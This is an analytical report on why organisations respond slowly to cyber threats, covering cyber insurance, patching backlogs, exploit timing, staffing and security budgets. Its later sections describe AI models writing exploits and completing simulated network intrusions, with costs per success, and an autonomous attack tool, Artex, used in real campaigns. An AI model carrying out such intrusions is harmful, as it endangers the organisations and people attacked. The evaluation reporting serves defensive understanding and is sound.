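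The odds of a breach were about 2.6 times as high for insured firms as for other firms, after adjusting for size, debt, industry and several other factors. The estimate is based on 547 observations and is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just above 1 to 6.6.

In a 2022 Sophos survey that Mott and colleagues cite, 89% of organizations hit by ransomware in the past year had cyber insurance, compared with 70% of the others. Moral hazard, in which insured firms take less care, would produce this pattern. So would adverse selection, in which the firms most at risk are the most likely to buy insurance. For example, a firm with millions of customer records has more reason to insure itself and is also a better target. Some victims may also have bought insurance after the attack, and the survey could not show which came first.

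Another problem is that Oyima-Antseleve's method of identifying insured firms could include firms that warn investors their insurance may not cover a cyberattack, and firms that say they have no cyber insurance. The measure may therefore partly reflect how much a firm worries about attacks.

Evidence on spending would be more convincing, but firms rarely publish their security budgets. Oyima-Antseleve uses general overheads and research spending as proxies for IT spending. Among firms that spend relatively little, uninsured firms with worse security ratings spent slightly more, which Oyima-Antseleve interprets as investment in defense. But that result is only weakly significant, and none of the spending comparisons found a statistically significant difference between insured and uninsured firms. The study therefore shows that insured firms suffered more breaches, but it doesn't show that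 they bought insurance instead of defense.

Security ratings based on outside scans may also be a poor guide to breach risk. SecurityScorecard's analysis found that firms with its worst grade were 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those with its best. Oyima-Antseleve's comparison found no measurable relationship between ratings and breaches after allowing for firms' other characteristics. That study's sample is too small to rule out a useful link, but insurers that use such ratings to set prices or conditions may be rewarding firms that are no less likely to be breached.

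### Why insurers learn slowly from attacks

Insurers often don't find out what went wrong in an attack, which makes it hard to work out which controls prevent losses, even for an insurer that handles thousands of claims. For *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) interviewed 69 people, mostly in the US, including lawyers, insurers and the technical specialists who investigate attacks.

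When an insured US firm discovers an attack, it calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically runs. The lawyers recommend investigators from the insurer's approved list and often hire them on the victim's behalf. If customers or shareholders later sue, they can demand the investigators' report, and a report that lists what the firm should have done helps their case. US law protects some communications with lawyers from such demands. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods link lawyers' leading role partly to their supposed ability to keep an investigation confidential.

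Courts have not always accepted that protection, and many lawyers therefore prefer to have no report. One lawyer told Woods and colleagues that about 75% of investigations used to end with a written report, but that at least 75% ended without one after a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on its breach. Another participant recalled a long argument over whether a report could say that a server "was vulnerable".

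Most insurers accept that they rarely see an investigator's report, because they would have to pay some of the damages if the victim lost in court. One of the largest US cyber insurers sees a report in fewer than 5% of claims. Insurers hear about many other cases over the phone, but phone calls make it hard to compare hundreds of victims and test whether, for example, those with offline backups lost less. Some underwriters complained to Woods and colleagues that they couldn't learn which controls were effective without reports.

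The conditions that insurers settled on in 2021 therefore came largely from the experience of their underwriters, claims handlers and investigators. They may well be the right ones, since they closely resemble government advice. But when attackers change their methods, insurers are likely to be slow to notice that a condition no longer helps or that they need a new one.

Lawyers disagreed about how much harm the missing reports do. Most thought victims were just as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, but some investigators said a written report helps a security team get money from its managers. Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers could ask for written findings after minor attacks, which rarely lead to lawsuits.

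Insurers have been more useful after an attack than before one. A small firm with no plan for an attack gets immediate access, through its insurer, to investigators and lawyers who have worked together before, usually at a discount. This can reduce the firm's losses even if the insurer did nothing to prevent the attack.

### What happens when prices fall

High prices drew in new insurers, and global cyber insurance prices began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, reports that Marsh's global index for cyber insurance fell 4% in the third quarter of 2026, its 13th quarterly decline in a row. US prices were flat after a run of declines.

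Competition makes strict conditions harder to maintain, because the threat of refusing coverage works only when most insurers would refuse. If one insurer requires MFA and a rival doesn't, a company that finds MFA too much trouble can switch to the rival. The first insurer may not mind losing a risky customer, but it no longer has any influence over that customer's security.

Dyson (2026) reports that insurers' prices in the UK fell by an average of 7% in the first quarter, by 12% for medium-sized companies and by 19% for those with revenues between £1 billion and £5 billion. A Marsh executive called the market "a bit of a bloodbath" and said that insurers were competing especially hard for first-time buyers. Because these organizations have not bought cover before, insurers have never pressed them to improve their security.

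So far, the evidence that competition has lowered prices and widened cover is stronger than the evidence that it has weakened security requirements. Some insurers now cover the profits a small supplier loses when an attack stops production at its main customer, as happened to Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers in 2025. S&P Global Ratings says that insurers have generally kept enforcing strong security requirements, and insurers told Dyson that they still turn customers away. But insurers have an interest in appearing disciplined, and it would be hard to detect a gradual loosening of requirements without before-and-after data on their customers' controls.

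Falling prices bring more small firms into the market. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 62% of UK firms with 10 to 49 staff reported having some form of cyber insurance, up from 49% a year earlier. Many small firms get their cover as an add-on to another policy. In the US, add-ons account for more than half of the roughly 4.7 million cyber policies but only about 5% of premiums. Insurers can therefore least afford to check the security of the customers who hold most of the policies.

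The US cyber insurance loss ratio, the share of premiums lost to claims, also rose for the second year running in 2025, to 53%, its highest since the ransomware surge. Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) quotes AM Best's warning that insurers will struggle to reverse the rise while prices keep falling. Part of the rise comes from a 30% increase in claims from third parties, such as customers whose data was stolen. Those claims can take years to settle, so insurers may not yet know how much they lost in 2025.

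### Insurers and AI-assisted attacks

Organizations have so far had little warning about AI from insurance prices. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts the JPMorgan chief executive's warnings with prices that were still falling in October. An organization that judged its risk by its insurance bill would have concluded that the threat from attacks was falling too.

Insurers may be right not to charge more yet. One insurer told Dyson that AI had so far mainly produced more convincing phishing messages and faked voices or videos, and that the industry hadn't seen many claims for attacks in which criminals used AI to find and exploit flaws rapidly. The insurance executive Jim Williamson argues in *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026) that the press has exaggerated the danger from Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is very good at finding software flaws, and that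 defenders hold the stronger position.

Insurance prices mostly follow claims already paid, so they react late to a new kind of attack. If AI-assisted attacks caused a surge in claims from late 2026 and insurers moved as slowly as they did after 2019, new conditions for coverage would become standard around 2029. Insurers could move faster this time because they already have questionnaires, scanning tools and a list of controls. Tom Draper of the insurance firm Coalition told Dyson that if attackers are using advanced scanning to find flaws, insurers need to do the same when they choose customers. Hemenway reports that underwriters were already looking more closely at AI-related risks in the third quarter of 2026.

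S&P Global Ratings thinks a gradual rise in insurance prices is the more likely of two outcomes. In the other, insurers keep charging too little, suffer losses for several years, and then raise prices sharply and tighten their requirements, as they did in 2021. In that case, bystanders would feel the most pressure only after many other organizations had been attacked.

Some insurers have instead started to exclude losses that involve AI, but most policies don't mention AI. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND reported this in September 2026 after examining the policy documents that US insurers file with regulators. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarizes their report.

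Some exclusions are meant for harm caused by a company's own AI, such as a chatbot that gives customers harmful advice, but a broadly worded one could also apply to attacks by criminals who use AI. A victim may have no way of knowing whether an attacker used AI. Earlier disputes over vague exclusions took years to settle. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers. They refused to pay, calling the attack an act of war, and a New Jersey court rejected that argument more than four years after the attack.

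In theory, an exclusion should encourage firms that know about it to protect themselves, because it leaves them with the whole loss. But Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies with such exclusions are unaware of them. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial reason to stress the problem. If she is right, though, these exclusions have removed companies' cover without giving them any reason to improve their security.

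## What slows defenders who want to respond?

Pressure from attackers or insurers speeds up only organizations that can respond faster. A firm that wants to patch but has lost track of its servers, or can't stop its production line, may stay just as slow no matter how much it stands to lose.

Two sets of data help distinguish defenders who are unwilling to respond from those who are unable to. SecurityScorecard's *The Fast and the Frivolous* covers 1.6 million organizations that the company scanned from outside between 2019 and 2022. These organizations typically took about a year to fix half the flaws in their systems, and many didn't know the flaws were there. Customers of the security company Qualys pay it to find their flaws. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that in 2025 these customers took a median of nine days after detection to fix flaws on the US government's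 list of those that attackers are exploiting.

The flaws on the government's list are more urgent than most, which explains part of the gap. But customers who pay for scanning presumably want to fix what it finds, so their delays are better evidence of inability. Four weeks after a flaw joined the list, 35% of cases were still open, and 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix.

### How much patching can a team do?

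Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3* compared about 300 organizations and found that a typical one fixes about 10% of its open flaws each month, regardless of size. SecurityScorecard found the same rate in a much larger sample. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8* later put the median at about 15%, while Bitsight's *A Mere Five Percent of Vulnerable Enterprises Fix Their Issues Every Month* found about 5% using a different measure.

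Suppose a team has 1,000 open flaws and closes 15% of them a month, while 150 new ones arrive, so the backlog stays steady. If new flaws start arriving twice as fast, the backlog grows, but so does the number the team closes each month. After t months, the backlog is 2,000 − 1,000 × 0.85^t. It reaches 1,500 in just over four months and levels off at 2,000, where 15% of the backlog equals the 300 new arrivals.

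That outcome is fairly mild, but it requires the team to go from 150 fixes a month to 300. If the team can't do more than 150, the backlog keeps growing.

| Months after arrivals double | Backlog if the team always closes 15% | Backlog if the team can close only 150 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,386 | 1,450 |
| 6 | 1,623 | 1,900 |
| 12 | 1,858 | 2,800 |
| 24 | 1,980 | 4,600 |

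Cyentia's finding compares different organizations instead of following one whose workload doubles, so it can't show which column is right. A company with ten times as many computers has roughly ten times as many flaws, but it also has more staff to fix them. In SecurityScorecard's study, organizations with ten or fewer open flaws took about a month to fix half of them, while those with hundreds took a year, which fits badly with a fixed share.

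Qualys's data are more useful here because they cover several years. Its customers had 296 million cases of listed flaws in 2024 and 527 million in 2025, a 78% increase, with each flaw on each machine counted as a separate case. The share still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%. By those figures, customers closed about 59% more cases within four weeks than a year earlier, which is much closer to closing a fixed share of cases than a fixed number. Some of the growth may be due to Qualys having more customers.

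Verizon, the telecom company, publishes an annual breach report that draws on the same Qualys data but asks when an organization has fixed a flaw on every affected machine. By that standard, the picture is worse. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives the main figures for more than 13,000 organizations:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
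| Listed flaws the median organization had to patch | 11 | 16 |
| Share of listed flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

The 43-day figure can only describe flaws that organizations finished fixing, since they did not finish fixing most of them. Multiplying the first two rows gives about four full fixes per organization in each year. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that teams had reached the limit of how many flaws they could fix.

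Both patterns can be true. Routine patching can grow with the workload because an automatic update fixes 1,000 machines almost as easily as 100. But somebody has to find the last few machines, work out who owns them and get permission to interrupt whatever they do.

Abbasi argues that no extra investment in staff, tools or process can close the gap, and cites Verizon's suggestion that patching that relies on human approval may have a "speed of light". Qualys sells the automated alternative, and its own data don't support such a rigid limit. Its customers' caseload more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, but the share of cases still open after four weeks fell from about 45% to 27%.

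The workload has kept growing since October 2025, when Verizon's data end. That was before what Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) calls the "explosion" in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 8,539 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, so the doubling in the example is realistic. But one update often fixes many flaws. Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449, compared with 309 a year before, according to The Next Web (2026), but that doesn't mean its customers had almost five times as many updates to install.

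A team can also reduce its exposure more with the same capacity by choosing better which flaws to fix first. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck first recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026. The number of newly published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number newly exploited rose only 10%. In Cyentia's simulation, fixing flaws with public attack code first reduced exposure 11 times as much as following standard severity scores. SecurityScorecard found no sign that organizations were fixing those flaws faster than others. Changing the order of work takes very few extra resources, so this is one of the clearer cases of security slack.

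### Patching time against attack time

Better choices help only if the patch arrives before the attack. Estimates of how soon attackers strike vary widely. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) tracks 332 exploited flaws across a network of 500,000 servers. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Rapid7's figure for the third quarter of 2026. The VulnCheck row below uses the breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

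| Share of exploited flaws attacked by then | Within a day of publication | Within a week | Within about a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdSec | 36% | 63% | 85% |
| Rapid7 | | 71% | |
| VulnCheck | 23% | | 39% |

VulnCheck's figures are lower partly because it includes old flaws that attackers had only just started using. In 30% of its cases, the flaw had been public for more than a year.

An organization that takes 43 days to finish patching is therefore late for between 40% and nearly 90% of the flaws attackers use. Other estimates of patching time are longer, such as the median of 87 days reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

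A US government directive now tells federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. In CrowdSec's data, an organization that always took 43 days would patch before the first attack on at most 15% of flaws, while one that always took three days would do so on between 37% and 64%. In VulnCheck's data, the figures are up to 61% for 43 days and at most 77% for three days. Patching after the first attack does not necessarily mean being breached, because that attack usually hits some other organization. But organizations that have not yet been attacked have less time to wait than administrators had before the Slapper worm, which took 45 days to appear.

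Even fast patching can't stop attacks that begin before a patch exists. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's security researchers estimated the average time from patch to first attack at 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and minus seven in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was available. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull this average down, and VulnCheck found that the share of flaws exploited by publication day fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in early 2026. Even so, an organization needs protection that doesn't depend on the patch, such as firewalls and separated networks.

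Once attack code is public, defenders have very little time left to respond. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that among exploited flaws with public attack code, attackers used 91% within 48 hours.

### The danger of moving too fast

The best-known argument for caution is the outage that CrowdStrike, the security company behind that figure, caused on July 19, 2024. It sent a faulty update to its security software on customers' Windows machines, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed machines often couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair many by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

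By comparison, WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses worldwide, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. A defender's mistake can therefore do as much damage as one of the worst worms, so managers have good reason to insist on testing updates first.

The CrowdStrike outage justifies only a short delay, though. The machines crashed almost immediately, so CrowdStrike could have caught the fault by sending the update to a small group first and waiting a few hours. It has since adopted staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive such updates. Some faults take longer to appear, but fear of a bad update can hardly explain most of a 43-day wait.

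### Too few people, or too little money for them?

ISC2, an association that earns its income from training and certifying security professionals, produces the most widely quoted staffing figures. In 2024 it estimated that 5.5 million people worked in security worldwide and that organizations needed another 4.8 million. The 4.8 million figure reflects what security staff say their organizations need, not how many jobs are vacant.

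ISC2's 2025 survey stopped estimating the worldwide cybersecurity workforce gap and asked about skills instead. Fifty-nine percent of respondents reported critical or significant skills shortages on their teams, up from 44% a year earlier. A third said their organizations lacked the resources to staff their teams adequately. Much of the apparent shortage of people is therefore a shortage of money to hire them, and should be counted at least partly as unwillingness.

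A single organization with enough money can fix a shortage of security staff within months. Bana and colleagues found that firms advertised more jobs after a data breach, with the increase peaking after three months, and a firm in a hurry can hire a contractor sooner. If all organizations hire at once, however, they are limited by how fast the workforce grows. ISC2 estimates that the security workforce grew by 8.7% in 2023 and by only 0.1% in 2024. Even at the faster rate, increasing it by half would take almost five years. In the meantime, organizations would mostly be bidding for the same people, and small ones would usually be outbid.

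Murphy and Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that if attacks rise sharply across the economy, organizations that waited to strengthen their security may have the budget to do so but be unable to find anyone to hire.

### Old systems and the organizations that run them

Murphy and Stone focus on what they call trailing-edge organizations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches promptly. They argue that these organizations have survived because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. In their view, AI makes more attacks worthwhile because it removes much of the need for skilled labor, lets less capable people attack and makes attackers harder to identify. It also shortens the time between a patch and a working attack. They conclude that trailing-edge organizations would have to become faster than today's leaders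 to stay safe.

The main example is the credit reporting company Equifax, which had security executives, an IT department and regular audits. In March 2017, the US government warned the company about a serious flaw in software it used to build websites. Equifax began patching immediately and believed it had finished within days. But its process relied on employees knowing what software ran on which machine, and they missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the breach.

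Equifax knew about the danger. A direct competitor, Experian, had suffered a breach of similar size a few years earlier. An audit had already identified eight weaknesses in Equifax's patching and recommended automatic patching tools and an accurate list of its equipment. Equifax could afford these improvements and set deadlines for them, but it missed the deadlines and still hadn't finished the work after two years.

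Some organizations can't patch old systems even when they know the systems are vulnerable. After Heartbleed, web servers needed only a simple update, but owners of industrial control systems and network equipment had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its software. That took weeks, and if the manufacturer had gone out of business, no update came.

Murphy and Stone predict that trailing organizations will invest more in security only after serious harm. Evidence from ransomware mostly fits this, since victims added core security products and bystanders on average did not. Popular websites fixed Heartbleed quickly, but they were mostly not trailing organizations, so they are a weak counterexample. MFA is a better one. It spread to many organizations that had never had a serious breach, but often because a supplier turned it on or required it. The prediction therefore seems about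 right for what trailing organizations do on their own initiative, but too pessimistic about how much others can improve their security.

In another way, the prediction is too optimistic, because even harm often isn't enough to make organizations respond. Few of the UK firms and charities surveyed about their worst incident had spent more on security afterward. Reacting to attacks may also be a poor use of money. Murphy and Stone cite a 2014 study of healthcare organizations by Kwon and Johnson, which found that voluntary investment before an attack was the strongest indicator of good security.

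### How managers decide

A breach can also divert effort from lasting improvements. Wang and co-authors (2025) find that breached firms increase their IT spending relative to the size of the business but start fewer new projects, which suggests that they put the money into repairing and running what they already have. That may be sensible in the first few months, but if a firm postpones replacing an old system, the weakness that let the attackers in could last longer because of the attack. Relative spending is also an imperfect measure of effort, because it rises when a business shrinks and its IT budget doesn't.

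*Shall We Follow?* (Shao, Siponen and Liu, 2020), a study of 106 Finnish organizations, found that concern for their reputations helped lead security managers to discount their own information and follow others. After a breach, a manager who did what everybody else did is easier to forgive than one who tried something unusual.

When organizations copy each other's security measures, an industry can be slow to start adopting a measure and then adopt it quickly. If every hospital waits until a third of the others have adopted a control, none will begin, even if all of them think it is a good idea. Once a regulator or an insurer pushes the first third to adopt it, the rest follow without further pressure. Copying also spreads whatever the leading organizations do, including measures that no longer work.

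Some organizations that appear unable to respond have decided, perhaps correctly, that their engineers' time is better used on other work. *Opportunity Cost and Missed Chances in Optimizing Cybersecurity* recommends comparing every security purchase with doing nothing. A tool that scans code for flaws looks worthwhile to the security team, but programmers have to sort through its findings, which slows software releases.

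### What money and AI can change

The table gives a rough judgment of how quickly a determined organization could overcome each obstacle.

| Obstacle | How soon money helps | What AI tools might do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine patching | Within months, through automatic updates | Pick out the flaws that matter to this organization |
| Forgotten machines | Within months, if somebody owns the task | Keep the list of equipment current |
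| Risk of faulty updates | Within months, through test machines and staged releases | Write and run more tests |
| Too few staff | Within months for one organization, years if all hire at once | Take over some monitoring and sorting of alerts |
| Old systems | Usually years | Help rewrite code, where the organization controls it |
| Slow or imitative management | Money alone does little | Little |

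AI looks most useful for finding forgotten machines. Murphy and Stone think that a system that reads network traffic and activity records could have found the application Equifax missed. It could also detect that an organization has turned off the feature containing a flaw, so the fix isn't urgent. In 2025 they were less hopeful about using AI to rework old code, which it did much worse than writing new code. AI models have improved a great deal since, but somebody still has to test the reworked code and switch the business over to it.

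Each organization also has to adapt these tools to its own mix of systems, which takes staff time that is already short. *Opportunity Cost and Missed Chances* warns against spending years on an automation system meant to handle everything, and suggests starting with a simple one for a single job, such as listing equipment. Letting AI install patches without human approval would save the most time, but it would also recreate the conditions of the CrowdStrike outage unless the organization still released updates in stages and could quickly undo a bad one.

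## How have defenders responded since AI made attacks cheaper?

By around the end of 2025, AI models could complete some hacking tasks for a few hundred dollars. The models became much more capable in April 2026, and large software makers responded within weeks by fixing far more flaws than before. Most other organizations have done much less so far, but it is too early to know how they will respond to the rise in attacks that began in the fall.

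### What an AI-assisted attack costs

The most direct measurements come from *When Success Rates Mislead* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Irregular gave a leading model of the time two tasks and recorded the total cost of all attempts, including failures.

| Task | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | $3.81 | 1.7% | $224 |
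| Move through a network and exploit a published flaw | $40.18 | 4.16% | $965 |

A success rate below 5% is little reassurance, because many criminals can afford $965. The figures don't show how far costs have fallen, because Irregular doesn't say what a human expert would charge for the same work. They also leave out any harm that failed attempts do to the attacker. The second task takes 24 attempts on average, and a real organization might notice and block the attacker before one succeeds.

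On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI saw less evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws, because earlier models were already good at that.

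Healey writes that Mythos Preview produced eight exploits for known flaws within a few hours, for well under $20,000. That is less than $2,500 per exploit. An attacker who makes $100 per victim would need at most 25 victims to cover the cost of one exploit, compared with 500 in the earlier example, where the code cost $50,000.

The cost of a complete break-in is harder to estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. In September 2026, *Machine Speed is a lie*, by MalwareTech, the researcher who activated WannaCry's kill switch, used this result to estimate a cost of $8,000 to $42,000 per successful attack. It notes that a criminal could hire several people for that amount.

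The true cost may be much lower than MalwareTech's estimate, which assumes the full price for all 100 million tokens (fragments of text) that the model could use in each attempt. An AI agent rereads much of the same text at every step, and AI companies usually give large discounts on text that a model has already processed. Verik Editorial's *The Architecture That Was Named* cites about $80 for an attempt of the same length with an earlier and cheaper model, Claude Opus 4.6. That isn't the price of a successful attack, because the model's best run completed only 22 of the 32 steps. A real attack could also cost more than a simulated one, because AISI's network had no active defenders.

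Attackers can also improve their odds by paying for more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that models got further the more computing power they used, with no sign of levelling off.

Prices from the spring are probably already out of date. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even that faster trend. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by December, two models had solved AISI's hardest simulation, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

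### Which attackers gained

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that cheap AI at first helped moderately skilled groups the most. Russian and Chinese state hackers already had most of the abilities that AI offers, while beginners often couldn't tell when AI-written code was wrong. Groups such as the Akira ransomware gang know enough to check the code but had lacked the resources to work at the speed and scale that AI allows. In 2025 and 2026, one skilled operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies, personally directing every stage.

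As Murphy and Stone argued, many organizations had been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* gives the example of a 50-person software company, which expert attackers have ignored because they have more valuable targets.

A free tool called Artex then reduced the skill attackers needed. A Chinese security engineer released it in the summer of 2026, saying it was for authorized security testing. A person sets a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents carry out the stages of the break-in. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that people with little technical expertise can use it to attack many targets at once. Some break-ins took less than three hours from the choice of target to control of a privileged account. Attackers mostly ran Artex on cheap Chinese models, so restricting access to Mythos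 did not stop them.

The developer withdrew Artex on October 8, but copies and a paid version kept spreading, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the withdrawal, though some belong to researchers and security testers.

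### The attacks of fall 2026

For much of 2026, one could reasonably doubt that cheaper hacking had changed much in practice. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that the early alarm looked excessive. MalwareTech argued in September that most criminals were not using generative AI. They had automated much of their work decades ago, could buy the rest as a service from other criminals, and succeeded often enough without AI. Attackers were getting faster, but this began before ChatGPT. By 2025, they took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they controlled to another machine or a more powerful account.

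As late as November 3, UK officials had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that attackers had reportedly used Artex to break into the European Commission in October.

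The FBI says attackers were using Artex by August. In one campaign, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting governments, police and other critical services since at least October.

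Neither agency gave a total number of attacks in these warnings, so MalwareTech's claim that most criminals don't use AI could still be true. Some of the rise may also reflect better detection, since the NCSC says these tools are noisy and easy to spot. The FBI also revised its claim that a single campaign had enabled access to more than 2,250 customer accounts at a backup service. The version of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) says only that attackers tried to sign in to them.

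Even so, criminals adopted AI sooner than MalwareTech's argument suggested they would. Part of that argument helps explain why. If criminals would rather buy a finished product than build one, they should adopt AI quickly once someone packages it for them, as the developer of Artex did.

MalwareTech's advice to get the basics right has held up better. The NCSC found that attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is strong evidence that many victims had protection they weren't using, but weaker evidence that the protection was easy to put in place. The new tools search exhaustively and can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. To be safe, an organization has to find all of its forgotten keys before attackers do, which is much more work than turning on a single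 control.

### Security budgets in 2026

Security budgets barely grew in 2026. The research firm IANS interviewed 500 US security executives for a report it published in September. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that median growth was flat and that 55% of respondents held or cut their budgets because of economic conditions. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026), which covers the same survey, reports that overall spending rose 5%, after rising 4% a year earlier.

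Both figures can be right, because a minority of growing budgets can raise the average without moving the median. If the 5% is a simple average and the 55% averaged no growth, the other 45% raised their budgets by an average of 11%.

Organizations changed what they bought more than how much they spent. Software rose from 29% to 35% of the average budget, just below the 37% spent on staff. If an organization's total budget stayed the same, that would mean spending 21% more on software and 8% less on everything else. AI was the most common priority for new spending, named by 69% of executives.

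Differences between companies suggest that money affected security budgets more than the threat did. IANS found that ownership and financial performance were the most important organizational factors in budget growth. Security budgets rose at 71% of venture-backed companies, compared with 52% of listed companies. Both groups faced cheaper attacks, so the threat alone can't easily explain the gap.

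Holmes describes a stronger response in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*. Buyers at large companies have significantly raised their planned spending on AI models that find flaws and on systems that monitor how employees use AI. This is compatible with the IANS survey, which covers a wider range of companies and shows that spending on software can grow quickly while total spending stays flat. Planned future spending may also differ from this year's budget. Some of it addresses a different problem, since monitoring employees' use of AI mainly protects a company from risks it created by adopting AI.

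IANS published its results in mid-September, too early to show how organizations responded to the fall attacks. Many organizations set budgets once a year, so the first budgets to reflect those attacks may be those for 2027. About a quarter of the executives expected to increase spending aggressively next year. Insurers had added little pressure by then, since their prices were still falling.

Budgets also miss emergency measures, such as taking a website offline until staff have installed a patch.

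### Spending and losses since 2017

Over a longer period, reported losses have grown much faster than security spending. The table compares worldwide spending, from forecasts by the research firm Gartner published in 2018, 2021 and 2025, with US losses from the FBI's annual *Internet Crime Report*. The FBI total includes business email scams, in which criminals use hacked or fake accounts to trick people into sending money.

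| | Security spending worldwide | All losses reported to the FBI | Business email scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $101.5 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.68 billion |
| 2020 | $133.8 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.87 billion |
| 2024 | $193 billion | $16.6 billion | $2.77 billion |
| Elasticity, 2017–2024 | | 0.26 | 0.46 |

Spending rose 90% in seven years, while total losses rose almost twelvefold. That gives an elasticity of about 0.26, calculated over many small steps as in the Gordon-Loeb example, where the rational firm's elasticity averaged 0.7.

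The comparison is too crude to show how strongly organizations respond to attacks. The FBI's total consists largely of fraud against individuals, such as fake investments. That kind of fraud gives a hospital little reason to buy more protection, so the low figure of 0.26 may understate how organizations react to their own risks. Business email scams are a closer match, but they are only one of the threats that organizations spend money to defend against.

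Two other problems make the elasticity look too high. Companies buy more security as they move more of their business online, whether or not attacks rise. The extra security also prevents some losses, so losses presumably grew more slowly than the underlying threat. Comparing spending with losses therefore overstates how strongly companies responded to that threat.

The elasticity for email scams is also unstable, at 0.27 for 2017 to 2020 and 0.93 for 2020 to 2024. Organizations probably didn't become more than three times as responsive, because their spending grew by just under 10% a year in both periods, while growth in losses from these scams slowed from about 40% a year to 10%. The steady growth in spending looks more like a trend than a response to losses. The figures also end before the AI-assisted attacks of 2026, so they cover a period when the cost of attacks was falling more slowly.

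### What software makers did

Software makers responded to AI much faster than their customers adjusted their budgets. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits for using it to secure important software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

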